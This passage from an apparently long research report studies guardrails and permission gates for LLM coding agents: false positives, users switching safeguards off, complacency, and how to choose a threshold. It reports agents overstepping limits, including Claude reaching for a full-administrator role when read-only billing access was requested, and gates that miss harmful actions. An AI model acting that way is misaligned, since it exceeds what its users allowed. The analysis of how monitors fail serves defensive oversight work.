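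These percentages are shares of reports that are wrong, not false positive rates. In the earlier auto mode example, 83% of blocks were wrong, and about one action in 90 would have to be harmful for that share to fall to 30%. But developers may tolerate a much higher share of mistakes from auto mode than from Coverity, because auto mode might wrongly block a developer once in several hours, while Coverity could give a customer thousands of reports at once.

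Bessey and colleagues also found that the first few reports mattered far more than later ones, and suggested that about three false reports at the start could be enough to make people dismiss the tool. If errors are independent, about 3% of users would start with three false reports when 30% of reports are false, and about 57% would when 83% are false.

Some reports that customers called false were correct. One programmer insisted that C allows writing one place past the end of an array, which it does not. For years, Coverity left out checks for bugs that arise when parts of a program run at the same time, because many users could not follow the explanations.

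*Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (Sadowski et al., 2018) defines an "effective false positive" as a warning that a developer sees but does not act on. A correct warning therefore counts as a false positive if the developer misunderstands it and does nothing, while an incorrect warning does not count if it leads someone to tidy the code. Google allows no effective false positives in checks that stop code from compiling, and less than 10% in checks that only comment on code under review.

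To enforce the second rule, Google puts "Please fix" and "Not useful" buttons on each comment. The team in charge turns off any check whose share of "Not useful" clicks passes 10% until its author improves it. In January 2018, developers clicked "Not useful" about 250 times a day and "Please fix" more than 5,000 times. One of the paper's authors picked the 10% limit "somewhat arbitrarily", not from an experiment, although they say it suits developers well. Coverity's 30% is also a rule of thumb, from people with long experience of one product.

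The wording of a warning can affect whether users believe it. One of Google's checks flagged mistakes in calls to a text-formatting function, and about once a week someone complained that it was wrong, but it was right every time. The complaints stopped after the team rewrote the message to explain which formatting codes the function accepts.

Users approve about 97% of the permission prompts in Claude Code, and Google's definition would count every approved prompt as an effective false positive. That rate would be a good reason to redesign the prompts, but it does not measure how many of the approved commands were safe. The definition would work badly for an answer filter, because someone planning an attack would also call a correct block "not useful".

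Johnson, Song and colleagues interviewed 20 developers for *Why Don’t Software Developers Use Static Analysis Tools to Find Bugs?* (2013). All 20 thought the tools were worthwhile. The table shows how many complained about each aspect of the tools they had used.

| Subject of complaint | Developers (out of 20) |
|---|---|
| Understanding the results | 19 |
| Customising the tool | 17 |
| Fitting it into their work | 15 |
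| The tool's output, including false positives | 14 |
| Using it in a team | 9 |

False positives are only part of the fourth group, which also includes long, badly organised lists of warnings. The interviews cannot show which complaint led people to stop using a tool, and a sample of 20 is too small to rank the complaints. But they suggest that developers could still avoid a tool after a company removed many of its false positives. Smith and Murphy-Hill (2020), in *Why Can’t Johnny Fix Vulnerabilities*, likewise blame poor interfaces for developers abandoning security tools.

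### Permission prompts in Windows Vista

User Account Control (UAC), which Microsoft introduced in Windows Vista, resembles the permission prompts that coding agents now use. When a program tries to change the system, Windows switches to a protected screen and asks the user to approve. UAC soon became notorious, and in 2008 the editor of a computer magazine wrote that most users turned it off almost immediately.

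Microsoft's *What Percentage of Consumers Have UAC Enabled on Windows Vista?* (2008) gives figures from nine million sessions in late 2007. UAC was on in 88% of consumer sessions, up from 84%, so the editor was wrong. About one session in eight ran without it, whereas a quarter of Claude Code sessions started in bypass mode in June 2026.

Microsoft counted sessions, so the share of users who had turned UAC off could be higher or lower than 12%. Some of those users had not made the choice themselves. Microsoft's *The Long-Term Impact of User Account Control* says shops were selling computers with UAC already off, and predicts that some people would follow advice to disable it without ever trying it. Neither group would have been reacting to false alarms. The rise from 84% to 88% is also hard to interpret, because more of the later sessions may have come from recent buyers, who had had less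 time to change the setting.

Most people left User Account Control (UAC) on and approved most of its prompts. *User Account Control* (Fathi, 2008), a post by the Microsoft vice president responsible for the core of Windows, reports that consumers approved 89% of prompts in the original version of Vista and 91% after its first major update. Over roughly the same period, the share of sessions with at least one prompt fell from 50% to 33%, mainly because software companies rewrote programs that had been requesting privileges they didn't need. People did not refuse a larger share of prompts as they became less frequent, though the remaining prompts may have been for changes that users wanted.

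Fathi worried that people were approving prompts out of habit. In one laboratory study, only 13% of participants could explain in any detail why they were seeing a prompt, compared with 83% for new designs Microsoft was testing for Windows 7.

People who turned UAC off to escape the prompts often didn't realise they were also disabling other protections. Microsoft's *User Account Control in Windows 7 Best Practices* explains that these included a mode that limited the damage a malicious website could do through Internet Explorer. It advises administrators who dislike the prompts to silence them and leave the rest of UAC running.

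### Browser warnings and their design

Web browsers provide much better data on whether people obey accurate warnings more often than inaccurate ones. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) covers about 25 million warnings shown in Firefox and Chrome to users who had agreed to share their data. The table shows how often users clicked through a warning to the site.

| Type of warning | Firefox | Chrome |
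|---|---|---|
| Malicious software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing (a fake site that steals passwords) | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Invalid security certificate | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Nearly all the malware and phishing warnings were correct. Certificate warnings, which appear when a browser cannot confirm a site's identity, were much less reliable, because a careless site owner can trigger one as easily as an attacker can. Users were more likely to obey the more accurate warnings, as the alarm research would predict, but the warnings also differed in content and in how serious they made the danger sound.

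Accuracy is unlikely to explain much of the 37-point gap between the two browsers' certificate warnings, since both checked for the same kinds of fault. One cause was that Firefox saved a user's decision to trust a site, whereas Chrome showed the warning again on every visit. Suppose someone turns back from one faulty site and visits a second one nine times. In Firefox they would see two warnings and click through one (50%). In Chrome they would see ten and click through nine (90%). Chrome also blocked users from opening some important sites with faulty certificates, such as PayPal. If users would have turned back from those sites anyway, this could account for up to 15 points of the gap.

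*Experimenting At Scale With Google Chrome's SSL Warning* (Felt, Almuhimedi and colleagues, 2014) tested the effect of design directly. For ten days in August 2013, Chrome randomly assigned some users to one of seven versions of the certificate warning. Users clicked through 67.9% of the standard warnings and 56.1% of those in a copy of Firefox's design. Because users were assigned randomly, each group should have met about the same mix of true and false warnings, so the 12-point difference must have come from the design. The paper estimated that Firefox's full design, which included a final confirmation box missing from the copy, explained between a third and a half of the gap in click-through rates between the browsers.

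Google later redesigned Chrome's warning, making the "Back to safety" button prominent and hiding the link to proceed under "Advanced". According to SecurityWeek, the share of users who obeyed the warning rose from 31% to 58% in an experiment, although people understood it hardly any better. Most companies could not expect as large a change from a modest improvement in accuracy. The result also means a low bypass rate can come from a design that steers people, whether or not they trust the warning.

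Akhawe and Felt found some signs of fatigue. Chrome users clicked through 81.8% of warnings about certificates from an unrecognised issuer, the most common kind, and 57.4% of warnings about expired certificates. Users also decided faster on the most common kind. But an expired certificate often appears on a site that worked normally the week before, so the warning may have surprised them more.

Clicking through a warning is a much smaller step than turning on bypass mode, because the browser still warns the user about the next dangerous site. The browser studies are therefore good evidence about why people override a single block, but only indirect evidence about why they remove a safeguard altogether.

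### When ignoring a warning is reasonable

Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, argued that users who ignore security advice are often right to do so. Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, reasoned that a precaution costs everyone time every day, while the attack it prevents harms only a few people. If the precaution lowers a person's yearly chance of harm by Δ*p*, and the harm costs *H*, it is worth taking only if

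yearly cost of the precaution < Δ*p* × *H*

In Herley's example, an attack hits 1% of users a year and each victim loses ten hours. The average loss is six minutes per user per year, so a precaution that takes each user more than about one second a day wastes time overall, even if it stops every attack. Herley also wrote that practically all the certificate errors people saw were false positives, and knew of no evidence that a certificate error warning had ever saved anyone from harm.

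The same reasoning applies to permission prompts. In the Codex example, a developer who spent ten seconds on each prompt would spend about 17 minutes reading per dangerous action. At the 13.6% catch rate of Anthropic's testers, catching one dangerous action would take about two hours of reading. Checking prompts would then be worthwhile only if the average dangerous action took more than two hours to fix, which is plausible for a production database but much less so for a disposable test folder. The estimate is rough because it combines figures from two companies, and because people who miss most of the dangerous commands probably spend less than ten seconds on each prompt.

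One difficulty with Herley's argument is that a safeguard can deter attacks that nobody then sees. Herley notes that phishing sites almost never used faulty certificates, because attackers preferred having no certificate to having one that set off a warning. If everyone ignored the warnings, attackers would have less reason to avoid them. An answer filter may similarly look useless in its logs because serious attackers have gone elsewhere.

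Also, the person who saves time by ignoring a warning may not be the one who suffers the harm. Herley pointed out that banks usually refunded customers who lost money to phishing, which made it even more reasonable for customers to ignore security advice. A developer who bypasses a security check at work saves their own time, but their employer may lose data. Even a developer who judges the risk correctly can therefore make a choice that is rational for them but bad for the company.

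### Other reasons people switch safeguards off

Interruption and delay can drive users away even when a tool is accurate. One developer told Johnson and colleagues that "if it disrupts your flow, you're not gonna use it", and others complained that tools took too long to run. But developers can also ignore a tool that doesn't interrupt them. Google first put the results of the bug-finding tool FindBugs on a separate web page, where hardly anyone looked at them. Google's developers also ignored compiler warnings, so the company turned the most reliable ones into errors that stop the code from compiling.

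The effort needed to bypass or turn off a protection also affects how many people do it, although one extra click makes little difference. In the experiment by Felt and colleagues, 98% of the people who took the first step past the Firefox-style warning also took the second. About 15% of users turned back at the third step of Firefox's real warning, which was more complicated. Fathi described UAC's off switch as "admittedly hard to find", whereas a Claude Code user can start bypass mode by adding one option to a command. This difference in effort could explain some of the gap between the two products' figures, regardless of their false positive rates.

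Developers may also be more willing than most people to override a safeguard. On Firefox, Linux users clicked through 34.8% of phishing warnings, compared with 8.9% for Windows users, although Linux gives no special protection against phishing. Akhawe and Felt suggest that technically skilled people may be less afraid of the risk. However, Linux users clicked through Chrome's malware warnings less often than Windows users did.

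Many people keep the default setting. When Firefox users chose to trust a site with a faulty certificate, a pre-ticked box offered to remember the decision permanently, and only about a fifth unticked it. According to Microsoft's *User Account Control (UAC)*, the company changed the default in Windows 7 so that UAC no longer prompted users when they changed Windows settings themselves. A change like that can reduce both false alarms and the number of people who turn a safeguard off, which makes it hard to tell afterwards whether people had been turning it off because of the false alarms.

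People are more forgiving of a tool that has helped them. Bessey and colleagues found that their easiest customers were teams that had just had a serious bug, if Coverity could find that bug in their code. A developer whose action gate has never stopped anything dangerous doesn't have this reason to forgive its false positives.

Some users have reasons to avoid correct warnings as well. One Coverity customer had fixed about 1,200 of 2,400 reported errors, then installed a new version that reported 3,600. The manager was furious because the upgrade seemed to undo the team's progress. Some companies refused to upgrade so that their error counts would keep falling.

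### How to test whether false positives are the cause

A company cannot learn much by checking whether users who encounter more false positives are more likely to use bypass mode, because many other things may lead them to use it. Heavy users, for example, encounter more false positives and also have more reason to want long, uninterrupted runs. A good test would change the number of false positives, keep everything else the same, and record who turned the guardrail off.

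The most direct way to test whether false positives make users disable guardrails is to assign users at random to different thresholds. Suppose one group's action gate wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions and another's blocks 0.8%. A developer whose agent sends the gate 60 actions an hour would see about 10 false blocks in a 40-hour week in the first group and 19 in the second. The stricter gate would also block more harmful actions, but if only one action in 1,000 is harmful, the agent would attempt two or three that week, so nearly all the extra blocks the developer noticed would be false positives.

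The test should count users who add broad allow-rules as well as those who turn on bypass mode, since both let actions skip the gate. If 10% of users in the first group turned on bypass mode within a month and 12% did in the second, the company would need about 3,800 users in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A large provider could easily run a test of that size, but most software teams could not.

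This experiment would still mix up lost trust with lost time, because each false block also delays work. A company could separate the two with four groups, combining few or many false blocks with a short or long wait after each. If users who saw more false blocks bypassed the guardrail more often even when the wait was very short, delay could not be the main reason. If they did so only when the wait was long, resolving blocks faster might reduce bypassing as much as a more accurate classifier would.

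Giving some users extra false blocks is unpleasant for them and could leave them less safe if they turn the gate off. A company could limit the harm as Google did in its Chrome experiment. Google assigned only about 10% of users to the seven versions, tried them first on a small scale, and was ready to stop any version that led more people to click through the warnings. A company could also compare its existing gate with a more accurate one, so that no group got worse protection than before.

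A staged rollout is the next best option. If a company gives a more accurate gate to some customers in March and others in May, it can compare how much bypassing changes in each group during April. The comparison is fair only if the company chooses the order at random, or at least not by who complained the most, and makes no other change to only one group.

Companies can also track users after a wrong block without changing the gate. For a classifier that gives scores, the best comparison is between users whose harmless actions scored just above the threshold and those whose harmless actions scored just below it. The actions are nearly alike, so chance largely determines which users are blocked. If the blocked users are more likely to turn on bypass mode over the following week, the wrong block probably caused the difference. But this would measure the effect of only one extra block, and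 a user may give up only after months of them.

Yan, Anthropic, and Zheng and colleagues ran experiments on approval prompts and refusals, but none recorded whether people switched a guardrail off. The usage figures from Anthropic, OpenAI and Amazon cover bypass, but they don't compare otherwise similar users who had met different numbers of wrong blocks. Any of these companies could test this with its existing data and users, and may have done so privately. Until one publishes the results, the claim that false positives themselves make people disable LLM guardrails rests mainly on analogy with older tools, where false positives were one of several causes.

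## Over-reliance on a guardrail that seldom interrupts

A guardrail with very few false positives gives users little reason to switch it off, but it may also lead them to stop checking the agent's work. Any harmful action the guardrail misses then goes ahead unchecked. This over-reliance is mainly a problem for action gates. An answer filter protects other people from the user, so an honest user's attention makes little difference.

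### Complacency and automation bias

Psychologists call it *complacency* when people monitor automation too loosely because it usually works. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) measured its effects in two experiments. Forty people flew a simulated aircraft on a PC for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system looked for malfunctions, and they had to catch any that it missed. The share of malfunctions that the system detected was constantly high or constantly low for some people, and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others.

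After about 20 minutes, people using a system with constant reliability were substantially worse at noticing its failures. For some of them the system was consistently unreliable, so predictability may matter as well as accuracy. When monitoring was the only task, people caught failures very efficiently, however reliable the system was. A developer who runs several agents at once and has other work to do may therefore be more likely to miss failures.

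Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the later research and found complacency in both novices and experts, which simple practice did not remove. They also discuss *automation bias*, the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of looking at the evidence. It can lead a developer to make an omission error, overlooking a dangerous command because the gate did not stop it, or a commission error, giving up on a harmless command because the gate wrongly blocked it. They found this bias in novices and experts, and in individuals and teams, and concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent it. A warning in the documentation that the classifier makes mistakes is therefore unlikely to keep developers alert.

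Some loss of attention is sensible, though. In the earlier example, auto mode let through 99,617 actions, of which 17 were harmful, or about one in 5,900. A developer who spent ten seconds reading each one would need about 16 hours to find one harmful action, even if they recognised it immediately. Few developers should read everything, but developers are over-relying on the gate if they also stop checking the few actions that could do serious damage, such as changes to a production database.

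### Longer runs and high-stakes work

Claude Code now works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the previous default, according to Vorwerck. Most of the interruptions that no longer happen were probably approval prompts for harmless actions, and developers are glad to be rid of them. But developers could also use each prompt to look at what the agent was doing. A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, told Vorwerck that employees no longer "have to monitor their agents for hours on end".

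Correct blocks can also encourage people to rely on a gate. At the software company Gusto, about 10% of sessions since mid-May had included a block by auto mode. An engineer there said the team could see it "blocks at the right time", which gave them the confidence to move quickly. However, a harmful action that auto mode missed would look like any other unless someone noticed the damage.

In its engineering account of auto mode, Anthropic says the gate is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action by hand. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, but to follow this advice, a developer must know in advance which work is high-stakes. In one incident inside Anthropic, someone asked Claude for read-only access to billing data, and Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control of the account.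 Auto mode blocked the attempt, but a developer could easily have thought the request too minor to supervise.

High stakes do not always make developers more careful either. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65 developers worked on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm. They reported approving actions without close review more often than other developers, for six of the seven types of action. They may use agents differently, so the survey doesn't show that high-stakes work makes people careless.

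### Whether people check when a guardrail is running

A direct test of over-reliance would give two groups the same agent and guardrail, tell only one group about the guardrail, and count how many of the guardrail's misses each group caught. None of the recent studies of agent oversight described here ran this test, but several came close.

In Yan's experiment, people blocked slightly fewer of the seven unrequested actions when a model chose which actions to show them than when they had to allow or deny every action. They did worse on six of the seven when the model screened actions, but the overall difference is small enough to be chance. The model sent them all seven for a decision, so the results cannot show whether people would have noticed an action it missed.

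Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, did test misses, though in code rather than agent actions. They asked 36 people to complete six Python tasks with a coding agent. Participants could not submit a task until it passed automatic checks, and the instructions explained that these checks covered only basic functions. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the checks missed.

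Participants fixed only 28 of these 71 hidden defects (39%), excluding one task with no usable result. They rated their confidence at four or five out of five for 34 of the 43 defects they failed to fix. In 65 of the 71 cases, they did at least one further check rather than simply trusting the existing ones, but it was often generic, such as running the supplied example again or asking the agent to check its own code. They produced a test result that could have revealed the defect in only 35 cases, and in five of those they did not realise what it meant.

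More skilled programmers fixed more of the defects, from about 17% for beginners to 39% for intermediate programmers and 57% for advanced ones, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no clear difference. Participants also improved from 28% in the first half of the study to 51% in the second, after seeing how their first three solutions had done, so feedback may help where a general warning does not.

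In two other tasks, the agent's code visibly failed the checks. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came in the next task, but only one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. An obvious failure may therefore make people alert only briefly, but the second figure comes from six people. Dissanayake and colleagues had no group without automatic checks, so they could not show that passing the checks made people less careful. They did show that people can know a safeguard's limits and still miss the defects it lets through.

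Experienced developers take similar shortcuts at work. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 of them, most at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. Some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. The developers wanted oversight to be efficient rather than perfect. They did much of it before the agent started, when they set limits or planned the work together.

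Developers who give agents more freedom do not seem to make up for it with other precautions. Wu and colleagues compared autonomy in 11 kinds of work with approval habits for seven types of action. In 48 of the 77 combinations, developers who gave more autonomy also approved actions without close review more often. The researchers found no clear link between autonomy and the use of safeguards in any of 110 comparisons. Only 20% of the developers logged or audited what their agents did. Reviewing the finished code is a poor substitute, because an agent can delete data or read a password without leaving any sign in the code.

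Some evidence also suggests that people stay involved. *SWE-chat* (2026), an analysis of real sessions with coding agents, found that users interrupted Claude Code on 3.5% to 5.2% of turns and asked for corrections after about 46% of prompts. They did so even in sessions where the agent wrote all the code. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users approve actions automatically more often but interrupt more often too. However, The Decoder describes the same study as finding little increase in intervention.

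But most of this attention probably goes to whether the agent is doing the job properly. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers said they stepped in when an agent misunderstood the task, and 34% when it was about to run a risky or destructive command. Someone who reads the result and asks for changes may never see the commands that produced it.

### How much protection human review was adding

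Little may be lost when people stop checking, because they were catching few dangerous commands anyway. In Anthropic's study of paid testers, auto mode missed 116 of 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers blocked only six of those 116. Having testers review every command in addition to auto mode would have raised the share blocked only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The testers blocked about 5% of the commands that auto mode missed and about 15% of those it caught. The commands that were hard for the classifier to catch were probably hard for people too, in which case a second check adds less than its overall catch rate suggests.

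Auto mode also seems safer in real use. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, looking for serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a production database. It found such harm in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users chose their own mode. One Gusto engineer switches out of auto mode when he works on production systems, and if many people do the same, serious accidents will be more common in manual sessions even if those people review carefully.

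The reply is weaker for developers who know their project. Anthropic found that when auto mode missed a harmful action, it had usually detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" has not clearly agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. The person who gave that instruction knows what they meant, whereas a paid tester in an artificial project has little information to judge by.

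Suppose a gate catches 83 of every 100 harmful actions. A user who catches 5% of the remaining 17 stops about one more, while a careful user who catches 60% stops about ten more. If the careful user stops checking, the number of harmful actions that get through rises from about seven to 17. That is still fewer than the 40 that would get through if the same user caught 60% of harmful actions with no gate. A careful user can therefore benefit from turning on the gate but still lose a good deal of protection by relying on it completely.

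### False positives and how carefully people look

A lower false positive rate can change both how many people bypass a gate and how carefully the rest watch the agent. Let *u* be the share of activity that goes through the gate, *c* the gate's catch rate, and *r* the share of its misses that the user catches. If nobody checks the activity outside the gate, and harmful actions are equally common inside and outside it, then

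share of harmful actions stopped = *u* × [*c* + (1 − *c*) × *r*]

The table shows an invented case in which a company replaces its classifier with one that produces fewer false positives but catches as many harmful actions.

| | Old classifier | New classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Activity that goes through the gate | 95% | 98% |
| Harmful actions the gate catches | 83% | 83% |
| Gate's misses that the user catches | 30% | 10% |
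| Harmful actions stopped overall | 83.7% | 83.0% |

Fewer people bypass the new classifier, but slightly more harm gets through because users have become less watchful. Less harm would get through than before only if users still caught at least 14% of what the new classifier misses. So the false positive rate at which the fewest people switch a guardrail off does not always lead to the least harm.

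If users caught only 5% of the misses with the old classifier and none with the new one, the new classifier would still stop more harmful actions overall (81.3% against 79.7%). An inattentive user can let through at most the 17% of harmful actions that the gate misses, whereas a user who bypasses the gate also lets through the 83% it would have caught. Reducing bypass is usually more important than keeping users attentive when the gate is good and users are careless, but attention matters more when the gate is weak or the user is careful.

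None of this justifies keeping false positives to hold people's attention. In the alarm experiment by Dixon and colleagues, people with an aid prone to false alarms seemed to watch the gauge more, but they responded more slowly to real failures. A wrong block also draws attention to a harmless action, while the dangerous one may come an hour later.

Planned reviews are a more promising way to keep people involved. *Hedwig* (2026), which proposes adjusting how often coding agents check in, surveyed 21 experienced users. Eleven wanted check-ins at important milestones, and two wanted them only when something risky or unexpected happened. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests letting an agent finish a logical unit of work and then showing the user all the changes together. This would suit code edits that the user can undo, but deleting a database needs a check beforehand.

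A company can also test whether its reviewers are still checking proposals carefully. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) describes "habituation testing", in which the company shows reviewers deliberately incorrect proposals and blocks those proposals before they can take effect. If reviewers caught 10 of 50, the company could estimate that they catch about 20% of incorrect proposals, with a plausible range of 10% to 34%. The planted proposals would need to appear during ordinary work, because people may look more carefully when they know they are being tested.

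## Choosing a threshold when false positives drive users away

The standard rule for choosing a threshold does not account for users who turn a guardrail off because of its false positives. When users can do this, the rule may lead to a setting so strict that more harm gets through than with a lenient one.

### The standard rule

The rule comes from signal detection theory, and it balances the cost of blocking a harmless action against the cost of missing a harmful one. It uses the likelihood ratio of a score, which is how many times as common that score is among harmful actions as among harmless ones. If *b* is the base rate, *C* the cost of a false positive and *M* the cost of a miss, the guardrail should block an action when

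likelihood ratio > ((1 − *b*) / *b*) × (*C* / *M*)

Suppose one action in 1,000 is harmful, a false positive wastes $2 of a developer's time, and a miss costs $500. The gate should then block any action whose score is more than about four times (999 × 2/500) as common among harmful actions as among harmless ones. An action just over that threshold is still about 99.6% likely to be harmless, but blocking it makes sense because a miss costs 250 times as much as a false positive.

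To turn a likelihood ratio into error rates, we need to know how well the classifier separates harmful actions from harmless ones. In the invented examples below, the two groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width, with averages three standard deviations apart, and a false positive always costs $2.

| Base rate | Cost of a miss | Likelihood ratio needed | Harmless actions blocked | Harmful actions blocked |
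|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $50 | 40 | 0.3% | 61% |
| 1 in 1,000 | $500 | 4 | 2.5% | 85% |
| 1 in 1,000 | $5,000 | 0.4 | 11.6% | 96% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $100 million | 0.02 | 42% | 99.7% |

Rare harm by itself calls for a lenient threshold, because nearly every block would be a mistake. But the rule depends on the base rate multiplied by the cost of a miss, so a very high cost can outweigh a very low base rate. In the last row, harm is 1,000 times rarer than in the others, but the expected damage averages $100 per request, so the rule blocks requests even when their scores suggest they are harmless.

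Many guardrails use a threshold chosen without weighing the harm of false positives against the harm of misses. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a test of guard models in Southeast Asian languages, notes that developers commonly block anything scoring above 0.5. If the scores were accurate probabilities, that threshold would be right only if a false positive and a miss were equally harmful. Two of the three models in the test, ShieldGemma 9B and LlamaGuard-3 8B, had the best balance of precision and catch rate on the benchmark at a threshold of about 0.1, but the threshold with the best balance isn't necessarily the one that does the least harm.

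The right threshold also depends on what happens after the classifier flags a query. *Deployment-Centered Evaluation* (2026) describes a model that predicts which queries to a clinical LLM system will end in a rejected response. When a positive result would withhold the answer, the researchers chose a threshold with 88% precision and three false positives in the test set. When it would only add a warning, they chose thresholds that caught 94% to 99% of the queries that led to rejected responses, and accepted many more false positives.

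Test sets with many harmful items distort the choice of threshold as well as the precision. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) compared policies on 125 coding-agent actions, with a penalty of 1 for a needless interruption, 5 for missing an action that needed approval and 50 for missing a catastrophe. Sending almost everything to a human gave the lowest total penalty. But 83 of the 125 actions were dangerous, because Turan chose mostly hard cases. If only one action in 1,000 were dangerous and the penalties stayed the same, the guardrail would need evidence about 2,000 times as strong to justify an interruption.

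### When users can leave

Let *t*(*f*) be the catch rate of a guardrail at false positive rate *f*, and *k*(*f*) the share of activity that still passes through it at that rate. If harmful actions are equally common inside and outside the guardrail, and nothing else stops them, then

effective protection = *k*(*f*) × *t*(*f*)

A stricter threshold raises *t* and lowers *k*. Effective protection peaks where a small further increase in *f* would raise the catch rate by the same proportion as it reduced the guarded activity:

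*t*′(*f*) / *t*(*f*) = −*k*′(*f*) / *k*(*f*)

The table uses the same invented classifier and assumes that *k*(*f*) = exp(−10*f*), so about 10% of activity leaves the guardrail at a false positive rate of 1%.

| False positive rate | Catch rate | Activity still guarded | Effective protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 46% | 99% | 46% |
| 1% | 75% | 90% | 68% |
| 1.4% | 79% | 87% | 69% |
| 5% | 91% | 61% | 55% |
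| 10% | 96% | 37% | 35% |

The gate stops the most harm at a false positive rate of about 1.4%. Raising that rate by 0.1 percentage points would produce a relative increase of about 1% in the catch rate, but would also reduce guarded activity by 1%. At 10%, the gate catches twice the share of checked actions that it catches at 0.1%, but it stops less harm because most of the activity has moved elsewhere.

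The peak is fairly flat. Any false positive rate between 1% and 2% gives at least 67.8%, compared with 68.6% at the peak, so a company would need only a rough estimate of *k*(*f*), which reflects how tolerant its users are. If *k*(*f*) = exp(−*af*), a larger *a* means less tolerant users.

| *a* | Activity lost at a 1% false positive rate | Best false positive rate | Catch rate there | Effective protection there |
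|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 7.0% | 94% | 87% |
| 10 | 10% | 1.4% | 79% | 69% |
| 100 | 63% | 0.2% | 56% | 45% |

Overestimating users' tolerance is the worse mistake in this example. A company that assumes *a* is 10 will choose a rate of 1.4%. If *a* is really 1, it gets 78% protection when it could have had 87%. If *a* is really 100, it gets only 19% when it could have had 45%.

This curve follows if each false block has the same small chance *h* of making a user switch the guardrail off for good. After *n* harmless actions, about exp(−*nhf*) of users still have it on, so *a* is *n* × *h*. If one false block in 100 drives a user away, *a* is 10 after 1,000 actions and 100 after 10,000. An agent that sends the gate 60 actions an hour would reach 10,000 in about four working weeks. A threshold that looks fine in a two-day trial could therefore be much too strict for a tool that people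 use for months, unless many users who switch the guardrail off turn it back on later.

Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, analysed the same trade-off for weather warnings. Under the standard rule, a forecaster should warn when the probability of an event exceeds the cost of precautions divided by the loss they would prevent. Roulston and Smith estimated that calling six villagers away from work for an hour would cost $60 and losing three sheep would cost $600. The shepherd boy should therefore have cried wolf whenever the probability of a wolf exceeded 10%, even if most of his alarms would be false. He may have been wrong to expect the villagers to reason the same way and tolerate the false alarms.

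In their simplest model, all forecast probabilities are equally common, and the share of people who respond to warnings equals the warning threshold *w*. Warnings cover a fraction 1 − *w*² of events, so people prepare for a fraction *w*(1 − *w*²). That fraction is greatest when *w* is about 58%. If precautions cost almost nothing, the standard rule would be to warn at almost any probability, but then hardly anyone would respond.

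In a more general model, choosing a threshold that allowed for lost compliance cut expected costs by more than half in the most favourable case, when confident forecasts were common and users were only moderately intolerant of false alarms. It cut them by less than 5% when events were rare and users were very intolerant, because those users responded only to near-certain warnings, which were scarce. Guardrails also detect rare events, so a company with very intolerant users may gain little from a better threshold and may need a better classifier.

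Turan simulated a related problem where the reviewer gets tired but never leaves. The simulated reviewer judges perfectly up to a limit, then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further review, down to 20%. With a limit of 25 reviews, 57% of dangerous actions got through when the reviewer saw every action. The best share to review was the riskiest 64%, which let 42% through. With a limit of 50, the best share rose to 72%. Turan acknowledges that these results follow from the assumed fatigue curve, and nobody has fitted such a curve to people reviewing agents' actions.

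### How quickly users leave

Nobody has published *k*(*f*) for an LLM guardrail. The closest physical equivalent comes from smoke alarms, which people can disable by removing the battery. In two trials, researchers randomly assigned households ionisation or photoelectric alarms. Ionisation alarms give more nuisance alarms, often from cooking, according to the University of Washington's *Not all smoke alarms created equal* (2008).

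*Randomized controlled trial of ionization and photoelectric smoke alarm functionality* (Mueller, Sidman and colleagues, 2008) followed 761 households in and around Seattle. After nine months, 20% of the ionisation alarms did not work, compared with 5% of the photoelectric ones. The most common reason was a disconnected or missing battery.

Yang, Jones and colleagues (2011), in *Do nuisance alarms decrease functionality of smoke alarms near the kitchen?*, found a smaller difference in 628 rural Iowa homes. At 42 months, 26% of households with ionisation alarms reported a nuisance alarm in the past year, compared with 13% of those with photoelectric alarms. About 80% of the ionisation alarms still worked, compared with 86% of the photoelectric ones. At 12 months there had been no clear difference. The type of battery mattered slightly more than the type of alarm. Only 40 of the 105 failed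 alarms had a missing battery, which means many of the failures were unrelated to residents' annoyance.

These trials are better evidence that false alarms lead people to disable a safety device than anything from LLM guardrails, because they assigned the alarm types at random. But the two types also detect smoke differently, so nuisance alarms may not explain the whole difference in how often people disabled them. Each trial also compared only two rates of nuisance alarms, so it can show the average rise in disabling between those rates but not whether the rise was steady. The rise per additional nuisance alarm also differed a good deal between Seattle and Iowa.

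For chatbots, Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, estimated how much a single refusal discourages users. The same model sometimes refuses and sometimes answers nearly identical prompts, partly by chance, so Kireyev compared how often users wrote again in each case. Of 13 combinations of model and user group with enough data, seven showed a clear drop after a refusal, ranging from 3 to 17 percentage points, and six showed no clear effect. The effect also varied within a single model. For GPT-4o, a refusal reduced replies by 7.6 points in general traffic but 2.9 points in a sample of riskier conversations.

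Kireyev's estimates cannot be converted into *k*(*f*). They cover whether someone continues a conversation, not whether they still use the product a month later. The users could not turn off the model's refusals, and some of the refusals were correct. Still, adjusting for the prompts made the estimates much more reliable than a raw comparison. For one model, Koala-13b, the raw comparison showed a drop of 21 points, while the adjusted estimate was about 3.

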